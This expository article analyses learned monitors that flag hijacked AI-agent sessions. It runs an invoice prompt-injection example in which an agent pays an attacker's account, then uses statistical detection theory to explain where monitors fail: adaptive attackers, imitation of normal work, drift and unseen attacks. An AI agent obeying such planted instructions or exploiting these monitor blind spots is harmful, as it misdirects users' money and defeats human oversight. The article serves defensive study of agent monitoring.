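# Learned anomaly monitors for AI agents trained on synthetic attack data

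## Monitors, traces and the rates by which they are judged

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a mail client, a payment service or a file store. The model writes a call, a program executes it, and the result goes back to the model as text, which it uses to choose its next call. Each session leaves a record of these calls and results. A learned anomaly monitor is a second system that reads the record, gives it a score, and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. It has learned from examples how ordinary sessions differ from sessions that went wrong. The idea comes from older work on network intrusion and payment fraud, where the events to be detected are also rare and there are few examples to learn from. Builders of agent monitors make up for the shortage by producing the attacks themselves, which affects what their success figures mean.

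### An invoice and five tool calls

Take an agent that handles mail and payments for a company. An employee asks it to pay the invoice that came from Brandt Paper this morning. The mail looks like the supplier's, but an attacker has put a line into it that addresses AI assistants and gives them a different bank account. The session then runs like this:

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Observation (what the tool returns) |
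|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search mail | sender "Brandt Paper", today | one message, number 4471 |
| 2 | read mail | message 4471 | invoice for €1,840, with a line telling AI assistants to pay into an account ending in 7752 |
| 3 | find payee | "Brandt Paper" | account on file, ending in 0313 |
| 4 | send payment | €1,840 to the account ending in 7752 | payment accepted |
| 5 | send mail | to the employee: the invoice is paid | sent |

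The table is a trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls, their arguments and what the tools returned. Many papers say "trajectory" instead, and they differ on what belongs in it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) includes the user's request. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a collection of labelled synthetic traces, also includes the reasoning the agent writes before each call. The choice matters because a monitor that isn't given the request cannot compare step 4 with what the employee wanted.

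The agent was hijacked by instructions planted in data it read, which turned it to the attacker's goal. Most papers call this indirect prompt injection. Greshake (2023) used that name in *Not what you've signed up for* to describe how attackers could steer an application remotely by placing prompts in data it was likely to retrieve. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation prefers the term "agent hijacking" in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The attack is possible because language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*. Their test environment includes a pair of banking tasks similar to the example, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the planted instruction is to send the attacker as much money as possible.

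Real attackers have had the same idea. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (October 2026), the security company Barracuda described an invoice email whose hidden text told an AI assistant to add a fake priority task with new payment details for a vendor. An employee would still have had to send the money, whereas the agent in the example sends it without asking.

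Pinjari and Saint-Germain assume that the attacker controls the content of an observation, but not the user's request, the model's weights or the tools' code. The defender sees the whole trace and has to infer the intent. In their labelling, step 2 of the example is the injection point, step 4 is hijacked and the other three steps are benign. In other hijacks, the agent may switch to the attacker's goal immediately and keep pursuing it, or take one or two steps towards it and then return to the user's task. If the agent reads the planted instruction and refuses it, the trace contains an attack but no hijack.

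Each step in the example looks normal, since the agent reads mail and sends payments every day. The hijack is visible only when the steps are combined, because the payment uses an account number that occurs only in an email and contradicts the company's records. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, call this a group or collective anomaly, in which each member of a series can look normal while the series as a whole is improbable. This is a good reason to score traces rather than single calls.

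### The score, the threshold and the counts

In the notation of Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, a trace τ is a sequence of steps,

τ = (s₁, …, sₘ), where each step sₜ = (aₜ, uₜ, oₜ)

consists of a tool name a, arguments u and an observation o. The monitor computes a number f(τ) and raises an alarm when

f(τ) ≥ θ.

Training produces the function f, which can be a regression on a few counted features, a neural network that processes the steps in order, or a large language model that classifies whether the latest action serves a goal the user never set. The operator chooses the threshold θ separately and can change it without retraining f. Each change trades missed attacks against false alarms.

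Now suppose that the company's agent runs 100,000 sessions a month and that attackers hijack 100 of them. (In reality nobody would know the second number. The arithmetic needs one.) Sessions in which the agent refused a planted instruction are among the other 99,900. Suppose also that some monitor, at some threshold, produces these counts:

| | Hijacked | Legitimate | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
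| Alarm | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| No alarm | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all sessions that are attacks, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacked traces that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of legitimate traces that the monitor flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 80 of 1,079, or about 7.4%.

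The detection rate and the false-alarm rate each stay inside one column of the table. Precision runs along a row, so it depends on how large the two columns are relative to each other. With prevalence π, detection rate d and false-alarm rate a,

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

For the example this gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999), again about 7.4%. When attacks are this rare, most alarms are false even if the false-alarm rate is small. A tester can also measure d and a on a test set that is half attacks, then use the formula to calculate precision at any other prevalence, provided that the attacks and legitimate sessions themselves stay the same and only their proportion changes.

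Older papers may define the false alarm rate differently. In *Using Artificial Anomalies to Detect Unknown and Known Network Intrusions*, Fan, Miller and colleagues define it as the share of alarms that come from normal connections. The monitor in the table would have a rate of 92.6% by that definition, compared with 1% by the definition used here.

Except for prevalence, these figures each describe the monitor at a single threshold, θ. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as θ varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a random attacked trace scores higher than a random legitimate one. If two attacked traces score 0.9 and 0.4 and three legitimate ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one attacked and one legitimate trace.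 The attacked trace scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC does not depend on prevalence, which makes it useful for comparing monitors but means that an operator cannot use it alone to predict the number of false alarms. It also includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use. For example, with 99,900 legitimate sessions a month, a threshold with a 20% false-alarm rate would produce almost 20,000 false alarms.

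### Three meanings of anomaly detection

In the strict sense, anomaly detection means modelling only normal behaviour. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality, which they formalise with a probability density p that describes normal data. A point x is anomalous when p(x) is at or below a small threshold, and −log p(x) can serve as its score. Such a monitor needs no attacks for training and could in principle catch an attack that nobody has thought of.

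However, some legitimate actions, such as the first payment to a new supplier, are improbable, while a hijack that pays a plausible sum to a plausible-looking account may not be. The company's own logs would also contain 100 hijacks a month, which the model would learn as normal behaviour unless somebody had found and removed them.

Fan and colleagues use the established term "misuse detection" for classifying known attacks. This task differs from anomaly detection, although papers often use the same name for both. The builder trains a model on labelled examples of normal behaviour and of attacks, and the model learns a boundary between the two. Fan and colleagues explain that learning algorithms usually draw only the boundaries they need to separate the classes in the training data, so a new kind of attack can fall on either side. Ruff and colleagues note that the task would be ordinary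 classification if the labelled attacks represented every future attack. Labelled attacks rarely do, because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly.

Most monitors that learn from synthetic attacks mix these approaches, using generated attacks in place of unknown ones. Fan and colleagues built an early version for network traffic. They made "near misses" by changing one feature of a real record at a time, labelled them "anomaly" and added them to the training data, with or without known intrusions. Because the training data now included examples labelled as anomalies, the learner had to draw a boundary around the normal records.

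The method explicitly assumes that the training data represent normal behaviour well enough that an example slightly different from them can safely count as abnormal. This is harder to accept for agents, because changing the payee in a legitimate trace may well produce another legitimate trace. Hard negatives, which are legitimate traces that resemble an attack, are therefore important. In one such trace, a supplier really has changed banks, and an employee has confirmed the change and wants the agent to pay into the new account.

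The mixture can also turn back into misuse detection without anyone noticing. If all the generated attacks come from a few templates, the monitor can learn just those templates. Its builders may still call the output an anomaly score, but there is no particular reason to expect a high score for other kinds of attack.

### Hijacks and the agent's own errors

Suppose nobody planted anything in the invoice mail, but the agent swapped two digits when copying the account number. The money still goes to the wrong place, and "abnormal" describes this session as well as the hijacked one. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls errors of this sort trajectory anomalies. It distinguishes three kinds: task failure, through faulty reasoning or a faulty call; inefficiency, where the agent loops or takes detours; and unwarranted continuation, where it carries on although the task is finished or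 impossible.

Errors and hijacks need different training data. To create an error, Liu and colleagues take a correct trace, damage one step and have a language model write the rest to be consistent with the damage. A hijack requires an instruction planted in an observation and an agent that then acts on it. The damaged traces contain no examples of an outsider's text changing what an agent does, and training on hijacks does not particularly prepare a monitor to detect loops. Pinjari and Saint-Germain also distinguish harmful behaviour that starts in the agent itself, such as leaking data without any injected instruction.

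Errors and hijacks also call for different responses. After an error, the agent can go back to the last good step and try again, but retrying after a hijack may only lead it to read the same mail again. The operator therefore has to find out which source to distrust and which other sessions have read from it.

### Why builders generate their attacks

Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown share of the sessions that a security team audits. Not knowing the share is as much of an obstacle as its small size, because hijacks that nobody notices are unlabeled in the logs, and the ones people notice are probably easier to detect. Companies also have little reason to publish these logs, because they contain private mail and payments.

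Public research has not filled the gap. Pinjari and Saint-Germain observe that benchmarks such as AgentDojo report the success rates of attacks against a live agent rather than labelled traces.

Searching for attacks in the wild provides only a little of the data a monitor needs. Google searched an archive of public web pages for planted instructions and found mostly what looked like experiments and pranks by individual site owners, although the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security firm Forcepoint made a similar search, and neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. However, Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling. Besides the planted instructions, a monitor needs records of agents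 that read such pages and obeyed.

Ruff and colleagues remark that many fields that use anomaly detection mostly cannot produce anomalies on purpose. An operator would not wreck a turbine to obtain data, for example. Agents are an exception, because a builder can run a copy of the agent with a fake inbox and fake money and attack it as often as the budget allows.

Synthetic attacks, produced by a program, a language model or a staged run, can replace real ones in several respects. The builder can generate any number of them, they can use the same tools as the company's agent, and the builder knows their labels in advance, including the step at which the instruction entered. If the builder stages the attack against a running agent, the trace also shows the calls that agent actually makes when it obeys.

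Synthetic attack data cannot show which attacks are common, because whoever wrote the generator chose the mix. The data may also contain a shortcut, a feature that separates the classes in one dataset but isn't part of what makes an attack an attack, such as a typical length or a phrase the generating model often uses. Stored attacks also stay fixed, whereas real adversaries, as NIST stresses, tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences. A detection rate of 80% on synthetic attacks therefore applies, strictly speaking, only to attacks from the generator that produced them.

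### Before the call or after the session

Abbasi and colleagues score each session once, after it has ended, and an alarm sends the trace to an analyst. They call this a post hoc audit. Its detection rate measures the share of hijacks discovered afterwards, not the harm prevented. In the invoice example, the €1,840 has gone by the time the alarm comes, but the company can still try to recall the payment, warn the real supplier and look for the same email in other inboxes.

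Other systems run during the session. *Agent-Sentry* intercepts tool calls and can block one before it runs. Liu and colleagues' monitor checks the trace at fixed intervals and, when it finds an anomaly, halts the agent before the next step. To save the €1,840, such a monitor would have to decide at step 4 from steps 1 to 3 and the arguments of the payment call, without the payment service's response or the agent's later actions.

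The monitor would also have to be fast. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) rules out large language models as judges for real-time use because they take more than half a second per verdict.

False alarms are also a bigger problem here, because each one interrupts somebody's work and the monitor has more chances to raise one. If a session has five calls and the monitor wrongly stops 1% of legitimate calls, independently of one another, it interrupts 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of legitimate sessions. For the company with 99,900 legitimate sessions a month, that is roughly 4,900 interrupted sessions. A monitor that scores each finished session once, with the same 1% rate, would raise 999 false alarms.

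## What classical detection theory assumes and where learned monitors break it

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company with the mail and payment agent has 999 false alarms to read each month, and it wants to catch as many hijacks as it can without exceeding that rate. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933 for someone who knows exactly how probable every observation is in normal operation and under attack. Builders of learned monitors still appeal to their result, although they seldom know these probabilities. Later statisticians relaxed some of the result's conditions, but a monitor trained on synthetic attacks violates several others.

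### The likelihood-ratio test

Let p₀(x) be the probability of an observation x in a legitimate session and p₁(x) its probability in a hijacked one (or the probability densities, if x is continuous). The likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x)

is how much more probable x is under attack than under normal operation. A likelihood-ratio test raises an alarm when Λ(x) is above a threshold η, stays silent below it, and at exactly η raises an alarm with some probability γ. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) states the Neyman–Pearson lemma in its usual form: if η and γ give a false-alarm rate of exactly α, no other test with a false-alarm rate of at most α has a higher detection rate.

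*Accelerating Discovery* (2026), a work on particle physics, proves the lemma with a Lagrange multiplier, and the argument is short. Let R be the set of observations that raise an alarm, with detection rate d(R) and false-alarm rate a(R). Charge η for each unit of false-alarm rate beyond α, and look for the R that maximises

L(R) = d(R) − η(a(R) − α) = ∫_R (p₁(x) − ηp₀(x)) dx + ηα.

The last term is constant. The integral is largest if R contains every x with p₁(x) > ηp₀(x) and leaves out every x with p₁(x) < ηp₀(x), which is the likelihood-ratio test. For that test a(R) = α, so L(R) = d(R). For any other R′ with a(R′) ≤ α, the penalty in L(R′) is zero or negative, so d(R′) ≤ L(R′) ≤ L(R) = d(R).

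The lemma amounts to spending a budget of false alarms where they buy the most hijacks. Suppose the company's sessions came in only four kinds, with these invented frequencies:

| Session | Share of legitimate sessions | Share of hijacked sessions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays an account that contradicts the records | 0.2% | 40% | 200 |
| pays a new payee whose account came by mail | 0.8% | 30% | 37.5 |
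| pays an account on file | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| makes no payment | 79% | 10% | 0.13 |

With a false-alarm budget of 1%, the company can flag every session of the top two kinds and catch 70% of the hijacks. If it used the same 1% to flag one in twenty of the sessions that pay an account on file, it would catch 1% of the hijacks. With a budget of 0.6%, the best test flags every session of the top kind and a random half of those with a new payee, and catches 55% of the hijacks. The term γ allows for this random flagging, although in practice most tests don't randomise.

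### Distributions known only approximately

In *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965), Peter Huber relaxed the requirement that the distributions be known exactly. He assumed that each specified distribution is right for a share 1 − ε of the observations, while the remaining ε can follow any distribution. A single strange observation can then overturn the ordinary test's result, because the test multiplies the ratios of many observations. If nine steps each have a ratio of 2, their product is 512, which is strong evidence of an attack. A tenth step with a ratio of 0.001 reduces the product to about 0.5.

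Huber addressed this by clipping each ratio between a lower and an upper limit before multiplying. If the lower limit is 0.1, the product in the example is still 51. He proved that, with limits suited to ε, the clipped test has the best worst-case performance over all the distributions he allowed.

A builder cannot calculate ε from synthetic attacks, because it depends on the real attacks that the synthetic data leave out. If ε were 10%, meaning that the other 90% of real attacks followed the synthetic distribution, a monitor that detects 75% of synthetic attacks would detect at least 0.9 × 75%, or 67.5%, of real ones, whatever the remaining 10% looked like.

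### Evidence that arrives step by step

A monitor that runs during a session can also decide when to stop observing. Under Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, the monitor adds each observation's log Λ to a running sum. It raises an alarm if the sum reaches an upper boundary and accepts the session as normal if the sum reaches a lower one. For a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the upper and lower boundaries are approximately log((1 − β)/α) and log(β/(1 − α)).

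Take steps whose scores are independent and follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, in legitimate sessions and N(1,1) in hijacked ones. A test of fixed length needs nine steps to detect 75% of hijacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Wald's approximation gives an average of about six steps for a hijacked session and fewer than three for a legitimate one. (The true averages are somewhat higher, since the approximation ignores how far the sum overshoots a boundary.)

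The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log Λ under the attack distribution, determines how fast the evidence grows. *Detectability of Subtle Anomalies in Dynamical Systems via Log-Likelihood Ratio* (2026) gives the expected sum of log Λ over N observations as N times this divergence. In the example, each hijacked step adds ½ to the sum on average.

Wald's test assumes that a session is hijacked from the start or not at all. In the invoice example, the agent did two ordinary steps before the planted line had any effect. E. S. Page's cumulative sum test of 1954 looks for a change at an unknown moment. It keeps a running total

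Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Λ(xₜ))

and raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a limit h. Because the total never falls below zero, a long innocent beginning cannot cancel what comes later. If the five calls have log ratios of −1, −1, −1, 2 and 2, their plain sum is 1, while Page's total reaches 4.

### A ceiling for every monitor

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "The monitor raises an alarm" is such an event. It has probability d under attack and a in normal operation, so for every monitor

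d − a ≤ TV(p₀, p₁).

In the table of four kinds, the top two rows are more common among hijacked sessions than among legitimate ones, by 39.8 and 29.2 points, so the distance is 69%. Flagging those two rows flags 70% of hijacked sessions and 1% of legitimate ones. The difference is also 69%, so the likelihood-ratio test reaches the ceiling here.

The bound matters most when an attacker imitates normal work. If the distance between the hijacked and legitimate sessions is at most 5%, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect at most 6% of the hijacked ones, or six of the company's 100 hijacks. More training data, a larger network or unlimited computing power would not raise that limit.

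However, the distance depends on what the monitor reads. The hijacked invoice session calls the same tools as a normal one, so the distance may be almost zero for a monitor that reads only the tool names. A monitor that also reads the arguments and observations can compare the payment with the account on file. The attacker can imitate much normal work but still has to move the money into his own account, which limits how small the distance can become when the record is complete enough.

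Repetition also makes an imitator easier to detect. If each session is within 5% of normal, the distance between ten independent imitated sessions and ten normal ones can be as much as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator who pools the sessions connected to one sender therefore has a higher limit on detection than one who judges each session separately. Pooling doesn't help against an attacker who needs only one payment of €1,840 and so has no need to repeat the attack.

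A large distance does not guarantee a high detection rate. The distributions N(0,1) and N(1,1) are 38% apart, so at a false-alarm rate of 1% the bound allows a detection rate of up to 39%, but the best possible test reaches only 9%. The bound also implies that Huber's approach fails for this pair once ε reaches about 28%, because the same distribution is then allowed as both "normal" and "attack", and no test can guarantee better than chance.

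### Synthetic attacks in place of real ones

The lemma requires p₁, the distribution of attacks. A builder who trains on generated attacks has q, the generator's distribution, while real attacks follow a distribution r. We can derive which of these the monitor learns.

Suppose a share s of the training traces are synthetic attacks and the rest are normal. The monitor outputs a number f(x) between 0 and 1, and training minimises the usual log loss, which is −log f(x) for an attack and −log(1 − f(x)) for a normal trace. The expected loss at a particular x is

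−s·q(x)·log f(x) − (1 − s)·p₀(x)·log(1 − f(x)).

Setting the derivative with respect to f(x) to zero gives

f(x) / (1 − f(x)) = [s / (1 − s)] · q(x)/p₀(x).

The ideal score thus increases with q/p₀, the ratio of synthetic attack to normal. The derivation does not use the distribution r. More data and a better network bring the monitor closer to q/p₀, but only the generator determines how close q/p₀ is to r/p₀.

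This limits what a builder can claim by citing Neyman and Pearson. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) justifies the score of its detector for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules, as an approximation of the log-likelihood ratio. It concludes that the training approximates "the most powerful statistical test possible". That holds for jailbreaks distributed like those in the training set, but a different distribution generally has a different most powerful test.

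A builder could instead compare new logs with old ones, without using the generator. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) uses a similar test, learning the ratio between unlabelled observations and a reference sample by minimising a loss. The observations are real, so any anomalies among them are too. But only 0.1% of the company's new logs would be hijacks, so the learned ratio would be 0.999 + 0.001·r/p₀. Even for a trace 200 times as probable under attack as in normal use (r/p₀ = 200), the ratio would be only about 1.2, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary trace's ratio of 1.

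The Gaussian distributions used above show how large the loss can be. Suppose legitimate traces score N(0,1) and synthetic attacks N(3,1). The likelihood ratio is exp(3x − 4.5), which rises with x, so the best test is a threshold on x. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Now let the 100 real hijacks differ from the synthetic ones:

| Attacks | Detection rate | Hijacks caught | Precision |
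|---|---|---|---|
| synthetic, centred at 3 | 75% | 75 | 7.0% |
| real, centred at 1 | 9% | 9 | 0.9% |
| real, in a direction the score ignores | 1% | 1 | 0.1% |

The false-alarm rate is 1% in every row, so nothing in the stream of false alarms warns the operator which row applies.

The two failures have different causes. With real attacks centred at 1, the monitor uses the best test, because the likelihood ratio of N(1,1) to N(0,1) also rises with x. The attacks are harder to detect, and the mistake is quoting 75% as the detection rate. In the bottom row, the monitor uses the wrong test. Suppose x measures how far a payment departs from the company's records, and an independent feature y measures how much mail the agent forwards to outsiders. If the generator produced only payment fraud, the learned likelihood ratio does not depend on y. Attacks that shift the mean of y to 3 without changing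 x then trigger alarms no more often than legitimate sessions do, although a threshold on y would catch 75% of them.

Adding mail theft to the generator would help, but the monitor would then detect fewer of the attacks it already covers. A rule that raises an alarm when either x or y is above 2.57 keeps the false-alarm rate at 1% and detects 67% of each kind of attack, compared with 75% for a monitor that uses only the relevant feature. With ten independent features and attacks that each shift one of them, the same type of rule detects 47%, because each feature needs a higher threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%.

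A longer session does not always help either. If every step had these distributions, the log ratio that the monitor learned would be 3x − 4.5 per step. A real attack centred at 1 would contribute −1.5 per step on average, so the longer it ran, the more strongly a sequential test built on synthetic attacks would tend to favour normal work. The average contribution would be zero for an attack centred at 1.5, halfway between the centres for normal work and synthetic attacks. *Detectability of Subtle Anomalies in Dynamical Systems via Log-Likelihood Ratio* derives the corresponding result for its own models, showing that the sum favours neither hypothesis on average when the truth lies midway between them.

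### Attackers who choose after the monitor exists

In the lemma, the attack distribution is fixed before the tester picks the best test for it. A real attacker can choose an attack after the test is fixed. In the example above, an attacker free to choose among the three rows would choose the bottom one, and the detection rate would be 1% rather than the 28% average of the rows.

Abbasi and colleagues state that the attacker in their threat model has no access to the detector and does not adapt to it. They audited eleven evaluations of trace detectors, and only the evaluation of Praetor, an automaton-based monitor, included adaptive attackers. Their audit was not a systematic review, but it suggests that most published detection rates were measured against attackers who chose their attacks without regard to the monitor.

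In classical theory, a tester who can list the attacker's options finds the mixture of them that is hardest to distinguish from normal operation, then uses the likelihood-ratio test against that mixture. Under suitable conditions, this test has the highest guaranteed detection rate. The rule that uses both x and y is a rough version of this test, since it detects 67% of attacks whether the attacker picks x or y.

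Builders of learned monitors can imitate this procedure by generating new attacks against the current monitor and retraining on them. The result depends on how well the generator searches, because an attack it never generates has no influence on the monitor. The classical guarantee, however, requires a complete list of possible attacks.

### Steps that depend on one another

Wald and Page multiply likelihood ratios, which is simplest when the observations are independent. The steps of a session are not independent, because they share a task, an employee and a supplier, and each call depends on the results of earlier ones.

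Suppose a monitor averages the scores of ten steps, and each score follows N(0,1) in a legitimate session. If the scores were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 1/√10, or 0.316, and a threshold of 2.33 × 0.316 = 0.736 would give a false-alarm rate of 1%. If any two scores have a correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

(1 + 9ρ) / 10.

With ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.742. The threshold of 0.736 is only 0.99 standard deviations above the mean, so the false-alarm rate is 16%. The company would get about 16,000 false alarms a month instead of 999.

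The operator can restore the false-alarm rate by raising the threshold to 1.73, but this does not recover the information lost to correlation. If a hijack adds 1 to the score of every step, the monitor would detect 80% of such hijacks with independent steps, but only 16% with the correlated steps and the corrected threshold. The average of ten steps with this correlation carries no more information than the average of 1.8 independent steps, and even an endless session would be equivalent to no more than two.

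Correlation can also cause an error in the opposite direction. We calculated earlier that a monitor judging each of five calls would interrupt 4.9% of sessions, treating the calls as independent. If the scores rise and fall together, false alarms tend to occur in the same sessions, so the monitor interrupts fewer sessions.

A learned monitor can avoid part of the problem by scoring the whole trace. If the operator then sets the threshold from the scores of complete legitimate traces, they don't need to know how the steps depend on one another, because the scores already reflect that dependence. Sessions can still depend on each other. If the same newsletter reaches 400 employees, the operator learns much less about normal behaviour from their 400 sessions than from 400 unrelated ones.

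### Normal work that changes

The lemma assumes that p₀ is fixed, but the company will hire people, change suppliers, connect new tools and replace the language model inside the agent. If these changes move the average legitimate score from 0 to 0.5 and the threshold stays at 2.33, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 3.4%, or about 3,400 a month. If the scores move the other way, there are fewer alarms, and the operator may not notice that detection has fallen too.

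Page's test is particularly sensitive to drift because it accumulates small departures. In a version built to detect a shift from N(0,1) to N(1,1), each observation adds x − ½ to a running total that cannot fall below zero. While the average score is 0, the total keeps returning to zero. If harmless changes raise the average to 0.6, the total climbs by 0.1 per observation on average and eventually reaches any limit.

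A learned monitor's picture of normal work comes from its training logs and stays fixed until someone retrains it, and the new logs may again contain undetected hijacks. A later section covers the losses researchers have measured when normal work shifts.

### Scores for traces unlike any in the training data

When p₀ and p₁ are known, the likelihood ratio has a definite meaning for every observation that can occur. A neural network also returns a number for every input, but training constrains that number only near the training data. For other inputs, the number depends on the architecture, the initial weights and how the program encodes a trace.

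Abbasi and colleagues give two examples. One of their representations counts how often the agent calls each tool that occurred in training. A trace made up entirely of new tools becomes a row of zeros, so a model that uses only these counts gives every such trace the same score, whatever the agent did. Their recurrent network has a special token for unknown tools. No training trace contained an unknown tool, so the numbers that represent this token kept their random starting values, which partly determine the score of a trace full of new tools.

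A density model of normal behaviour may not avoid the problem. In principle, it should assign a low probability to a trace unlike anything in its training data. For several years researchers expected this approach to work, but they then found that it could fail badly on images.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow can compute the exact density it assigns to an image. They then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher density. Because each image has 3,072 colour values, this means the model assigned a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two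 other types of density model behaved in the same way, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

Their explanation was that the house numbers have roughly the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they "sit inside" the other set. Single-colour images had the highest density of all in the experiments. The same thing happens with an ordinary Gaussian in many dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, yet almost no samples fall there because there is so little volume nearby. An observation at the centre would therefore be very odd but still get the best possible score.

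A similar error can occur with traces. A density model for sequences multiplies the probabilities of the steps, each of which is at most 1. A hijacked session of three common calls can therefore easily be more probable under the model than a legitimate session of twelve calls, because it is shorter.

These results are for models from 2018, and replies came quickly. Nalisnick and colleagues point to two remedies from the same period. Choi and Jang scored images by how an ensemble of models behaved, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich showed the model some outliers during training. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) tested newer density models and judged them by how well a simple classifier could separate the two image sets from the likelihood alone, rather than by how high a likelihood they reached.

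Better models can reduce estimation errors, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020) showed in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the difficulty remains even when the estimated density is exactly right. A density is probability per unit of something, so it depends on the units. Suppose 1% of the company's payments lie evenly between €10 and €11 and half of them lie evenly between €1,000 and €10,000. A payment of €10.50 then has a density of 0.01 per euro and one of €5,000 has a density of 0.00006, so the larger payment is the anomaly. If the program records the base-10 logarithm of the same payments, the densities are 0.24 and 0.64, and the smaller payment is the anomaly.

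Le Lan and Dinh proved that this freedom is almost unlimited. For practically any ranking of the observations, some reversible re-encoding makes the true density produce that ranking. One re-encoding makes the density the same everywhere, so no observation stands out. A density threshold therefore assumes that a particular representation of the data is the right one, and few builders of density-based detectors justify that assumption.

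A likelihood ratio does not have this weakness, because re-encoding the data changes both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But a ratio needs a second distribution, which Le Lan and Dinh describe as an explicit guess about the anomalies. Density scoring can also be seen as a ratio test, with a uniform second distribution. A builder who models only normal behaviour therefore still assumes that attacks are spread evenly over the chosen representation.

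Their proof applies to continuous data, but a trace consists mostly of discrete items. They expect the choice of categories to cause similar problems for discrete data. For example, a payment of exactly €1,840.00 is rare if the log records amounts to the cent, but common if it records only the range "€1,000 to €5,000".

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) assumed that normal data and outliers never overlap, and concluded that estimation error rather than representation explains the results on images. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this assumption because a little noise is enough to make image distributions overlap. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no test can beat chance when nothing is specified about the outlier distribution, a more basic point on which the two groups agree.

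### When unseen attacks are unlearnable

Learning theory studies whether a monitor can learn to detect attacks without seeing any during training, a problem it calls out-of-distribution detection. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave the first systematic answer. In its definition, a learner gets only normal examples. It succeeds if, for every combination of normal and outlier distributions in some allowed set, its error approaches the lowest possible for its type of model as the number of examples grows.

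If the set contains all combinations, no learner succeeds, except in trivial cases where the model has only one way to separate normal from outlier. Learning fails because the two can overlap. Suppose some traces can come from both legitimate and hijacked sessions. The best decision is to pass these traces when attacks are rare and flag them when attacks are common. The normal examples look the same in both situations, so the learner cannot determine which decision is right.

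Forbidding overlap between normal and anomalous data is not enough to make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues proved that, even for models of limited complexity (finite VC dimension), detection remains unlearnable if the model can accept infinitely many inputs as normal and can also flag any given input. This is surprising because a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a model can learn ordinary classification. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved corresponding results for AUROC, so ranking inputs instead of using a fixed threshold does not remove the difficulty.

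A later reply, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025), was partly more pessimistic. It dropped all limits on the model and still found detection unlearnable when the only assumption is that normal and attack traces don't overlap. Any finite sample fits infinitely many distributions of normal traces, so a trace missing from the sample may be normal under one and an attack under another. If attacks make up a share π of the sessions, no learner can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π). For the company, this means no learner can guarantee fewer than 99.9 expected wrong decisions in 100,000 sessions, while a monitor that never raises an alarm makes 100.

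The same two groups also found conditions under which detection is learnable:

| What the builder may assume | Is detection learnable from normal examples alone? |
|---|---|
| overlap is possible | no |
| no overlap | not in general; yes if the number of possible inputs is finite and the model is flexible enough |
| a gap of known size between normal traces and attacks | yes |
| no overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly at a known rate | yes |
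| no overlap, and normal traces fill a convex region with a continuous density | yes |

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two senses of "yes". In the stronger sense, the builder can calculate beforehand how many normal examples are enough for a given error. This is possible with a gap or a smooth density if the normal traces lie in a region of known size. For the convex region, the answer is "yes" only in the weaker sense that the learner eventually succeeds, but the builder can't calculate beforehand how many examples it will need.

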